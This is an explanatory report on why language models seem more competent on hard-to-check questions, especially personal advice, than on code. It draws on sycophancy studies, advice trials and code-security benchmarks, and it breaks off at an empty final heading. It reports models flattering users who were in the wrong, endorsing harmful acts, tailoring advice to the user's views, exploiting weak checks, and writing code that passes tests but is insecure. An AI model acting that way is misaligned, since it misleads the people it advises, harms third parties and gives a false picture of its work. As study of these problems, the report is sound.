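# Hard-to-check questions and the illusion of competence in language models

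## What makes an answer hard to check, and what would an illusion of competence be?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models further to answer questions. People ask them about almost everything, from programming to grief, and can check some answers far more easily than others. A hard-to-check question is one where the person asking would need a lot of time, money or effort to detect a wrong answer, or could not detect it at all. Models can seem wiser about these questions, such as how to handle a family falling-out, than about software. That impression may be accurate, or it may arise because people notice bad code far more often than bad advice.

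Suppose a user asks a model for a short program that sorts ten years of photographs into folders by date. The user runs it and gets an error message at once. A second version runs but puts every picture from 2019 into a single folder, which the user notices within a minute. The user then asks the same model how to make peace with a sister after a row over their mother's flat. The model recommends a letter that apologises for the tone of the argument and doesn't mention the money. The user sends it. The sister sends a brief, polite reply nine days later, and by spring the two are on speaking terms.

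The user now knows most of what matters about the program but very little about the letter. The letter may have healed the breach. It is also possible that a phone call would have healed it in an evening, that the sister would have come round by herself, or that the silence about the money will cause a worse quarrel later. All of these fit what the user saw. Even if the advice was as bad as the program, the user would come away thinking the model was a poor programmer and a decent counsellor. Economists call a service like the counsellor's a credence good, because the buyer cannot judge it even after using it.

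### The cost of a check

Asymmetry of verification is the difference between the effort of producing an answer and the effort of checking it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives sudoku as an example: solving one means trying many candidates, but anyone can confirm a finished grid by checking its rows, columns and boxes. Adding two 900-digit numbers has almost no asymmetry, since the obvious way to check the sum is to do it again. Sometimes an answer takes more effort to check than to produce. Someone can propose eating only bison and broccoli in two seconds, but finding out whether the diet benefits a population would take years.

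Translation is similar to the 900-digit sum, as Mochen Yang (2026) points out in *LLM's Verification Problem*, because properly checking a translated paragraph means translating it. Developers often use a second model to check the first, but Yang concludes that where checking is about as hard as solving, it is unclear how much credibility the second model adds.

People can shift the asymmetry by doing some work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a programming problem. Either makes a tedious check quick, but nobody has an answer key for the question about the sister.

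How hard an answer is to check depends on the specific claim, so whole subjects can't be sorted into easy and hard. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) measures this difficulty claim by claim, using logic puzzles that ask, for example, who owns which pet. One clue may be enough to refute the claim that the Dane owns the dog, while refuting another claim about the same puzzle can require combining as many as sixteen. A program found the fewest clues needed to refute each wrong answer, and a scripted user then pressed that answer on eight models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. The models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations where one clue would have refuted it, and in 29.7% where the refutation took four or more. Two of the models also faced the harder claims with reasoning at its maximum, and neither adopted any wrong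 answers.

So the difficulty of checking depends on the claim and on the checker's resources. Some claims about a program are easy to check, such as that it runs or that it sorts the photographs, while others are hard, such as that no stranger can break into it. Advice about the sister might likewise rest on something the user can look up, such as the legal deadline for contesting a will.

### Four reasons an answer resists checking

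Researchers often group the difficult cases together as "hard to verify" or "fuzzy". The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares this to splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens. Another LessWrong post, *Benchmarking Real Work*, calls a task fuzzy if its goal is unclear, or if the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether someone has reached it. For the person who asks a model a question, it helps to distinguish four obstacles to checking the answer.

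The most familiar obstacle to checking an answer is a lack of expertise. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), a study of how students perceive and detect AI errors, students had little trouble with invented references because they could look up whether a paper exists. They missed flawed reasoning, which takes knowledge of the field to spot. This obstacle depends more on the asker than on the question, and someone who can afford a specialist can often remove it.

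Sometimes an answer is hard to check because the result comes late. A forecast about an election three years away cannot be checked until the election is over, though checking it is then easy. Even then, one outcome reveals little about how good the forecaster is. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event does not happen, the forecast may still have been a good one. Judging the forecaster takes many forecasts, which means waiting longer.

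Waiting to see how things turn out does not show whether advice was good if no one can see what would have happened without it. Medicine has the same problem. *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* (Hartman, 2009) reviews the reasons a patient may improve after a worthless treatment. Many illnesses pass by themselves. Patients also tend to seek help when their symptoms are worse than usual, so the next measurement will probably be closer to their average whatever the doctor does (regression to the mean). Seeing a confident practitioner can also bring relief (the placebo effect). Doctors bled their patients for millennia, and both doctors and patients believed it worked. A controlled trial addresses the problem by comparing treated patients with a similar group that goes without the treatment. Family quarrels plausibly follow the same course as symptoms, since people look for advice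 when things are at their worst. Some improvement would then follow both good and bad advice, and there is no control group to show whether the advice helped.

The last obstacle is disagreement over what counts as a right answer. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith names philosophy, futurism and some political debate as fields where people have to rely on "just thinking about it" and have a much weaker record of reaching consensus than in ordinary science. A question is unverifiable, the extreme case of hard to check, when no accepted test will settle the answer in a useful amount of time.

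Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts part of this into mathematics. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling, R*, as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the user's prompt resolves. The shortfall then splits in two:

1 − R* = δr + δu

The term δr stands for information that exists but is missing from the prompt, and δu for matters of taste or judgment that have no fixed value. Both are zero for a formal proof. A medical diagnosis has a positive δr, which further tests could eliminate. Open-ended advice has a positive δu, which no amount of information will eliminate. The scheme is helpful on disputed standards, but it covers only whether the facts determine an answer, not whether the person asking could recognise it. A proof counts as fully verifiable on this definition even if its reader cannot understand any of it. The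 scheme is also a little coarse about advice, which can involve both facts and judgments. Whether two sisters are speaking a year later is a fact, but people can dispute how much it should weigh against money or self-respect.

Most fields meet several of the obstacles at once, in different strengths:

| Field | Missing expertise | Late result | Unseen alternative | Disputed standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
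| Code | Often, though running the program helps | Seldom for a crash, often for a security hole | Seldom, as the user can change a line and run it again | Seldom |
| Medicine | Usually | Days to decades | Yes, for a single patient | Sometimes, as when longer life competes with comfort |
| Forecasts | Sometimes | Always | Only for "what if" forecasts | Seldom, if the wording is exact |
| Personal advice | Less than one might think | Weeks to years | Almost always | Partly |
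| Philosophy | Often | Often no result ever comes | Seldom the main trouble | Yes |

Personal advice is hard to check for a different reason. A user who asks for help with a letter to their sister knows her far better than any expert does, and certainly better than the model, which has only one side of the story. But the user can't see how she would have responded to a different letter.

### Messy tasks and hard-to-check tasks

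Advice is also messy, meaning that nobody could write down a rule for what makes it good. Anthony DiGiovanni's *"Messy" tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks* distinguishes messy tasks from hard-to-check ones, which are easy to confuse. DiGiovanni had found language models useful for feedback on writing, including a fairly complex philosophical piece, and wondered whether this was evidence that their abilities extend to hard-to-check work. DiGiovanni tentatively concluded that it was not.

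Feedback on an essay could count as successful because the writer finds it reasonable, or because the revised essay does its job better, which for a philosophical essay means leaving readers with more informed and sensible views. The writer's reaction is easy to observe, though the mental process behind it is messy, and DiGiovanni thinks it impressive that models can learn to satisfy it. Hardly anyone ever measures whether the revised essay does its job better. A model could therefore become very good at making suggestions that writers find reasonable without becoming good at improving essays, and its suggestions would look just as impressive.

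DiGiovanni grants that a writer's satisfaction and actual improvement in the writing presumably go together to some extent, and that human editors rely on this all the time. But the correlation could be weak, and its direction could vary with the context. Satisfaction is evidence of better writing only to the extent that the two are correlated, and a satisfied writer is badly placed to find out whether they are.

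### Apparent quality, real quality and the gap between them

Apparent quality is how good an answer seems to its reader. Real quality is how well the answer serves its purpose, whether or not anyone can tell. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early list of such contrasts, such as persuading someone versus helping them work out what is true, and raising people's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live well.

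Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, separated a model's apparent competence from its actual capability in an experiment. Each of 162 people used one of six models for three tasks: recreating a picture with an image generator, drafting a message for a job application, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of letters. Everyone first read an introduction to the model, which for two thirds of them described a stronger or weaker model than the one they would get. Before starting, people who read the overstated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who read the understated one. The gap was smaller after the three tasks but did not close. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and human raters spot-checked the scores. Quality rose with the model's true capability and did not depend on the description. The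 scores also did not predict how a person's opinion of the model changed.

Apparent quality can therefore change while real quality stays the same. This experiment cannot show whether the gap between them grows as checking gets harder. The description had the largest effect on how people worked in the funny-phrases task, which had no right answer, but everyone did that task last, so the order of the tasks may explain the difference.

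An illusion of competence, in the sense that matters for the comparison between quarrels and software, is a gap between apparent and real quality that is wider where answers are harder to check. The widening is essential. If every answer seemed better than it was by the same amount, users would overrate models across the board and still rank their skills correctly. (The phrase has other uses. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) it refers to models that score well on a benchmark because they memorised its answers.)

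### Three explanations to tell apart

If models seem better at advising people than at writing programs, undetected errors alone could explain the difference. The detection rate is the share of a model's errors that its user notices, and the lower it is, the better the model looks at the same level of skill. If this is the explanation, the difference should disappear once users learn how the advice turned out. Another possible cause is training for approval, in which developers reward answers that people like, and the answers become more likeable without becoming more useful. The gap should then widen as that training proceeds. Models could also be more skilled at giving advice, because people have written a great deal about family quarrels and advice can still be useful despite small imprecisions that would crash a program. In that case, the advice should also do better when someone compares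 outcomes.

All three could be true at once, though many researchers believe the opposite of the last. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) reports "some consensus" that language models are bad at hard-to-verify tasks. It gives the standard explanation that one training method favours tasks where good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart.

That method is training on checkable rewards, or reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model produces many attempts, which are checked by a program or against an answer key, and training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with tests, formal proofs and games among the fields that allow it. A check in these fields can cost a fraction of a cent and take milliseconds, according to *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling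 for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), so developers can run millions of them. Wei's more general "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train a model to do it. But passing the check is only a proxy for the goal, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that models can exploit a check that captures the goal badly.

Preference training works without an answer key. People or other models choose which answers they prefer, and developers train the model to produce answers like those. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the raters' preferences and scores the answers of the model being trained. Raters can judge only what they perceive, so the training rewards apparent quality directly and real quality only to the extent that raters can recognize it.

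Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Researchers have linked it to preference training, since people tend to rate agreement highly. Sycophantic answers don't always sound like flattery. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model answered that the behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

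A model's own confidence could help readers decide which hard-to-check answers to believe, if it were reliable. Calibration is agreement between how confident a source is and how often it is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated source gives at 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A source can have either without the other. For example, a source that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to believe. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that the stated confidence of a model that runs on users' own devices averaged about 99%. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence about 53% of the time on trivia questions and 52% on school mathematics,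 counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

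## How good is the personal advice that people rate so highly?

The belief that language models give good personal advice rests mostly on ratings. Researchers show people a reply from a model and one from a human, and ask which is better. People often pick the model's. These ratings measure how good the advice seems. The user who wrote to their sister could have rated the advice on the day they sent the letter, nine days before any answer came. Since 2025, a few studies have also looked at what people did next or how they felt weeks later, and the results are much less impressive.

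### Who rates the advice, and against what

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from language models with advice from Reddit users. The researchers took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a forum for people who struggle with self-discipline. For each post, they collected the comment readers had voted highest and another highly ranked one, then had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, write replies. The 161 judges had jobs such as teacher, recruiter, counsellor and personal trainer. The paper calls them experts but acknowledges that they may not technically be. For each of two posts, each judge read the four unlabelled replies, scored them on six qualities such as clarity and likely effectiveness, and then ranked them.

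The judges preferred the replies from both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 to the top Reddit comment, even though the models' style was recognizable. At the end, the judges marked the replies they thought a model had written, and they marked the models' replies far more often than the human ones. They found GPT-5 slightly less eager to please than GPT-4o and scored it a little lower on almost everything else.

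The models' lead grew when the researchers asked the judges to imagine the poster following each piece of advice for several months and to rank the replies by long-run benefit. These rankings were guesses about outcomes. Nobody contacted the posters, and the judges had no way to check their guesses.

In a follow-up with 49 judges, a model edited the top Reddit comments, under instructions to make small changes and keep the original message. The edited comments ranked first for "best overall", ahead of edited GPT-4o replies, but their average length had also grown from 113 words to 317. The edits may have filled real gaps in the advice, or the judges may have taken a longer, tidier answer as a sign of care. The researchers deliberately let the lengths vary, so their results can't separate these explanations. Earlier studies with older models, some in clinical settings, had found similar preferences,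 and Kumar and colleagues note that researchers commonly attribute them to structure and framing.

People don't always prefer AI advice. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) had people rank three pieces of advice on a financial problem, written in the style of an AI, an expert and an online community. With the labels removed, 47.8% put the expert-style advice first and only 20.7% the AI-style advice. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that people rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten dimensions, though the difference in overall quality was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also thought the AI advice was harder to read and more likely to mislead a novice. How highly people rate a model's advice therefore depends a good deal on what they compare it with. A popular Reddit comment is a few lines from a stranger, so a model's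 higher rating than that is weak evidence about how it compares with a good counsellor.

The Reddit and finance studies both used single written replies, but people who bring a problem to a chatbot usually have a conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) set up live chats about a charitable donation. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and had to say how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others decided alone. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers. The researchers told everyone whether they would meet a person or a model, so the comparison was not blind.

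People rated the model as more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as better, each by about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a very large difference for a study of this sort. But average donations were similar, at £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

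The experiment can't test whether the advice was good, because there is no correct amount to donate. It does show that people can think highly of advice without it changing what they do. One likely reason is that the model and the human advisers recommended nearly the same thing. When they named a figure, it averaged £36.70 for the model and £35.90 for the humans. But when the researchers had the model make the decision itself, with no user, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. Maier and colleagues think the model shifted its advice towards the views of the person it was talking to.

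### Two to three weeks after the conversation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the largest trial of what happens after people get personal advice from a model. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which had 2,302 participants, broadly representative of the UK population, recruited in July 2025. Each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions about it and then chatted with GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

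The researchers randomly assigned people to one of nine versions of the chat. In eight, the model advised on the person's own problem. These eight covered every combination of three instructions, each switched on or off: to put safety first, to suggest concrete steps, and to use what the participant had written about themselves in the questionnaires. In the ninth, the control, people talked with the model about a hobby or interest. About 95% of the participants came back two to three weeks later. They reported whether they had followed any advice and repeated the well-being questionnaires they had filled in before and after the chat.

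Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, because the model gave them suggestions too. Giving the model personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two instructions made no reliable difference. People with very severe problems followed the advice least often, at 62%. The rate varied little with how consequential the advised step was or how hard it was to undo, and it stayed above 60% even for high-stakes advice.

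To test whether the advice helped, the team combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one well-being score. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes on their troubles. By the follow-up, the two groups had similar scores. The share of people who had crossed the clinical threshold for depression or anxiety was also similar, at roughly 6 to 8% in each condition.

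People who followed the advice reported feeling better for it, and rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who ignored it. But the hobby group, which served as the control, showed nearly the same difference between people who followed the model's suggestions and people who didn't. Without that group, the advice would have looked successful, because three quarters of users followed it and those who did reported feeling better. People who act on suggestions may just be readier to change something, or more inclined to give an encouraging answer.

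However, the trial did not include a group that talked to a human adviser or a group that had no conversation. If any friendly chat improves well-being a little, the hobby conversations may have helped as much as the advice did, and comparing the two groups would not reveal either effect. General well-being is also an imprecise measure of whether advice helped, since sound advice on asking for a pay rise may not change someone's answers to a sleep questionnaire within three weeks. Finally, the trial relied on participants' own reports that they had followed the advice.

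Participants also did not see everything GPT-4o wrote, because a second model screened each message and GPT-4o had to replace any that were flagged as potentially harmful. The team later reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of all messages contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such message. That rate is low, but each participant had only one short conversation, mostly about ordinary problems. People in serious distress who talk to a chatbot for months may fare differently.

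Even professionals often disagreed about how harmful a piece of advice was. To build the filter, Luettgau and colleagues paid licensed clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors to grade AI advice from safe to severely harmful, using written criteria. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the field, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then set aside the least consistent graders and the most disputed examples. A user with no written criteria and a stake in the answer is unlikely to judge more reliably.

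### When the adviser takes the user's side

Users' well-being scores could also miss harm to other people. Suppose the user was in the wrong about the flat, and the model assured them that they had nothing to apologise for. The user might feel fine three weeks later even if the sister does not.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models for this sort of sycophancy. Among replies that clearly took a position, they measured how often the model endorsed what the user had done or meant to do. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The team also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether they behaved badly. The voters had decided against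 the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51%. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful conduct, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

The paper's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. Stanford University, where most of the team works, says this is an average over the general requests and the Reddit posts. The figure must therefore be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

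Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how affirmation affects the person who receives it. In two, participants imagined being the offender in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read one reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight turns. The table gives the effect of an affirming reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

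| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | Live chat about a real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
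| Wish to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In every column, people preferred the reply that made them surer of themselves and less willing to make up with the other person in the conflict. Some participants also wrote that person a letter. After a critical reply, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after an affirming reply. Preference training with raters like these would reward the affirming reply.

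Participants did not seem to notice when a model was affirming them. Stanford University reports that they called the affirming and critical models objective equally often. They rated the same AI-written text 0.64 points higher in quality when the researchers presented it as a person's work, but it swayed them about equally under either label. So people rate advice somewhat lower when they think it comes from a machine. Participants in the donation study knew they were talking to a model, so they must have liked its advice enough to outweigh that penalty.

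These experiments had no neutral condition, so every participant heard either approval or criticism. The team had tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. Without a neutral group, it isn't clear how much of the difference arose because affirmation made people stubborn and how much because criticism made them contrite. If most of it came from the criticism, an ordinary affirming chatbot would leave its users' attitudes roughly unchanged.

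The live chats, the most realistic of the three, have another problem. The researchers knew only the participant's version of the conflict and, according to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), had asked for ambiguous conflicts. If a participant's friend really did let them down, being less eager to apologise does the participant little harm. In the imagined conflicts, the only basis for treating the participant as in the wrong was a vote by Reddit users.

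### Reddit's verdict as a standard

The comparison between the voters and the models is fairly even, because the voters were numerous, had no stake in the conflict, and judged from the same one-sided account that the models received. But the voters endorsed none of the posters because the researchers kept only posts where the voters had condemned the poster. A new group of equally strict humans would almost certainly side with a few of the posters, which would make the models' 51% look a little less extreme.

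Reddit users may also be harsher than most people. Maier and colleagues object that arguing is the norm there, which was one of their reasons for recruiting live human advisers. They classified the donation chats with the same instructions that Cheng's team had used. The model affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations and the human advisers did so in 47%, while outright challenges were almost absent from both. A gap of 40 percentage points therefore remained even when the humans were friendlier. But the model wrote about eight times as many words per conversation, so it had many more chances to say something affirming.

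Shaoshuai Meng, a life scientist at Peking University, questioned the baseline in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). Meng accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect and that sycophancy is a predictable result of training on users' preferences. But Meng argued that top-rated comments and expert replies may not resemble real social life, because humans flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). A less sycophantic model might also seem less empathetic, and fewer people would use it.

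Cheng and colleagues conceded part of this in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026). They argued that no single group of humans is the right comparison, because people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. They defended disinterested strangers as one sensible choice and added that the result held when they used the judgments of paid online workers. They left open whether the models would look better or worse compared with the user's own friends.

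Knowing how much friends flatter would help test the claim that models are unusually sycophantic, but it would help much less in judging whether the advice is any good. If friends flattered just as much, the models would be no worse than friends, and the person in the wrong would still have heard that they were right.

Rates of sycophancy also depend heavily on how it is defined. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) used an automatic classifier to check real conversations with the company's own model for signs such as unwillingness to push back and praise out of proportion to an idea's merit. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic found these signs in only 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures call for some caution because Anthropic was measuring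 its own product. Users would have great trouble showing that the model was wrong about relationships or spirituality, so the higher rates fit an illusion of competence, though people may also press harder for agreement on matters so close to them.

### Repeated advice

A single conversation may reveal little about the effects of regular use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind analysed data from 992 people who discussed set relationship topics, such as how to repair a strained friendship, with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot drew on summaries of earlier conversations for some participants, on a long questionnaire completed beforehand for others, and on no personal information for the rest.

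Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14 points per session in all three groups. Participants also felt closer to it and became slightly more willing to take its advice, but their ratings of how appropriate its replies were stayed flat. Some may have tried the advice and seen it work, but five days is a short time to mend a friendship, and familiarity alone could produce the same rise in ratings. The analysis also excludes the roughly 10% of participants who dropped out, some of whom may have liked the chatbot less.

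Akbulut and colleagues also report that after the five days, people in two of the groups said they were less comfortable than before about asking acquaintances, friends or experts for advice. Those whose chatbot used the questionnaire showed no such drop. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so it is hard to be sure that the chatbots caused the drop. If they did, that matters because a friend who knows both sisters is one of the few people who could notice that the advice about the letter was bad.

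Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Three groups talked to versions of GPT-4o that affirmed the user's views, stayed neutral or challenged them, and a fourth group used no AI. Users described something unwise that they had done or were considering, so that flattery could do harm. People who talked to the affirming version found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on the advice. But their emotional well-being was no better, and they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group.

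The same team asked 500 people to try all three versions, unlabelled, and say which they would like to keep talking to. A majority, 54.6%, picked the affirming one. They mostly said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, and they were no more likely than people who picked another version to say their choice gave the most useful advice. This complicates the idea that flattery fools users. Some apparently distinguish a pleasant conversation from good advice, and their high ratings may accurately reflect how pleasant they found the conversation.

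### Overrated, or bad?

In the plainest sense, advice is bad if it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it. None of these studies shows that models' ordinary advice does this. Luettgau and colleagues came closest to testing it, and found that people who got advice ended up no better or worse off than people who had chatted about gardening or football.

The case for real harm is strongest when the user has behaved badly and the model approves. If the Reddit voters were right, the 11 models gave the wrong answer to about half of such users, and Cheng's experiments suggest that this kind of approval makes an apology less likely. But nobody followed the conflicts to see whether the relationships suffered. An additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, also gives some reason for doubt. One conversation with the affirming model did not make participants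 blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than one with the neutral model. Blame is different from willingness to apologise, so both results can be true, but the effect of approval may well be smaller when the alternative is neutrality instead of criticism.

There is much better support for the claim that people overrate the advice, in the sense that their enthusiasm exceeds any benefit researchers have detected. It is impossible to say by how much, because trust ratings and well-being scores have no common unit, and no trial has compared a model, a friend and no adviser on whether the problem itself improved. Such a trial is feasible. Researchers could randomly assign people in the middle of a family quarrel to one of the three, then ask the relative they quarreled with three months later whether the situation had improved. Medical advice is easier to assess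 because a later diagnosis can sometimes show whether it was right.

Most of the outcome evidence is also about GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. Newer models may give better advice, although the much more recent GPT-5.5 still affirmed nearly nine in ten users in the donation study. None of these studies compared advice with a task that is easy to check, so they cannot show that people overrate a model's advice more than the software it writes.

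## Do errors in code really surface quickly?

The contrast between family quarrels and software depends on users soon noticing bad code, as the user did with the program that sorted photographs. Suppose the same user asks a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, to put the photographs on a private web page where relatives can log in. This one change to a small program can go wrong in several ways, some of which take far longer to notice than others.

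| What can be wrong | How the fault comes to light | Roughly how soon |
|---|---|---|
| The program does not compile or start | The computer stops with an error message | Seconds |
| It gives wrong results on known cases | A test runs the code and compares the result with the right one | Minutes |
| It does something other than what the user meant | People use it, and an aunt can't find the wedding pictures | Days |
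| The code is hard to maintain | Somebody tries to change it | Months |
| Strangers can get at the photographs | A security review, or a break-in that somebody notices | Months, or never |

The times are rough, but their order would hold for most software. The quick checks are quick because a machine does them. Compiling, which translates code into a form the computer can run, exposes mistakes such as a missing bracket. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include, and most people who ask a model for a web page don't know what a security test would look like. A page that leaks the photographs also looks the same as one that doesn't. Whether the page is secure is therefore a hard-to-check question for its owner, much like whether the letter to the sister was a good idea.

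### Code that works but is not secure

Several benchmarks measure how often working code has security holes. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) is named after the habit of letting a model write software while barely reading the code. The agent that solved the most tasks ran on Claude 4 Sonnet. It produced working code for 57% of them, but 79.3% of those working solutions were insecure.

Models newer than Claude 4 Sonnet have the same trouble. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave six frontier models 450 tasks based on 150 real-world vulnerabilities. The code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, depending on the model, but the best model wrote code that both worked and was secure in only 25.1%. Letting the agents work for more turns did not make their code more secure. They almost never closed a security hole that depended on an unstated rule. On the photograph page, such a rule might be that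 cousins may see the wedding pictures but not the hospital ones.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classified 170 security failures in code that had passed functional checks. In 52 of them, the agent had added a new security hole. In ten of these, it had written a secret, such as a password or a signing key, directly into the program. This mistake is easy to overlook because the login that used the secret often worked correctly.

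These figures do not measure how much everyday code is insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* consists entirely of tasks where a security hole is a known danger, so 25.1% would be a poor guess for a program that sorts files on one person's laptop. But the benchmark used tests to find the holes, and once an expert has written a test for a particular hole, checking another program for it takes almost no effort. Someone with the right test can easily find a fault that the owner of the page can't see.

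Sometimes a user may only need to ask an agent about its code to find a security hole. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave agents identical tasks alongside either secure or insecure existing code, and found that they copied holes from the insecure code into their own. The agents often recognised these holes when asked to review or explain what they had written. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that, among working solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the secure ones more often came with planning and testing aimed at security. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that the model often has the relevant knowledge and does not apply it. A user who doesn't think to ask about security may never learn of the hole.

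### Patches that pass the tests

Maintainability is harder to test for than security because it depends partly on the judgment of the people who look after the code. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to judge AI-written fixes from SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, a model tries to fix problems reported in real open-source projects, and each fix, or patch, is graded by running tests.

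Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They saw every patch that had passed the tests and a few that had failed, and decided whether they would merge each one (accept it into the project). They also judged 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

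The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR scaled the models' results to that rate. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would score 50%. Even after this scaling, the models' acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points below their test pass rates. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Some rejections were about style, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch had passed the tests but broke something else in the project or did not properly fix the reported problem.

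The 68% figure shows that maintainers disagree with past decisions quite often, so part of the standard is taste. To see how much this mattered, METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this looser standard. The models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so fussiness over final details can't explain the gap.

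The models were also at a disadvantage because they had one attempt each and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, and today's models may well do better. The study is more useful as evidence that a test score can mislead than as a measure of current models' ability.

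Tests can mislead in the other direction too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which leading models' pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests failed correct code because they required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault human reviewers chose most often. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

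### What developers believed about their own speed

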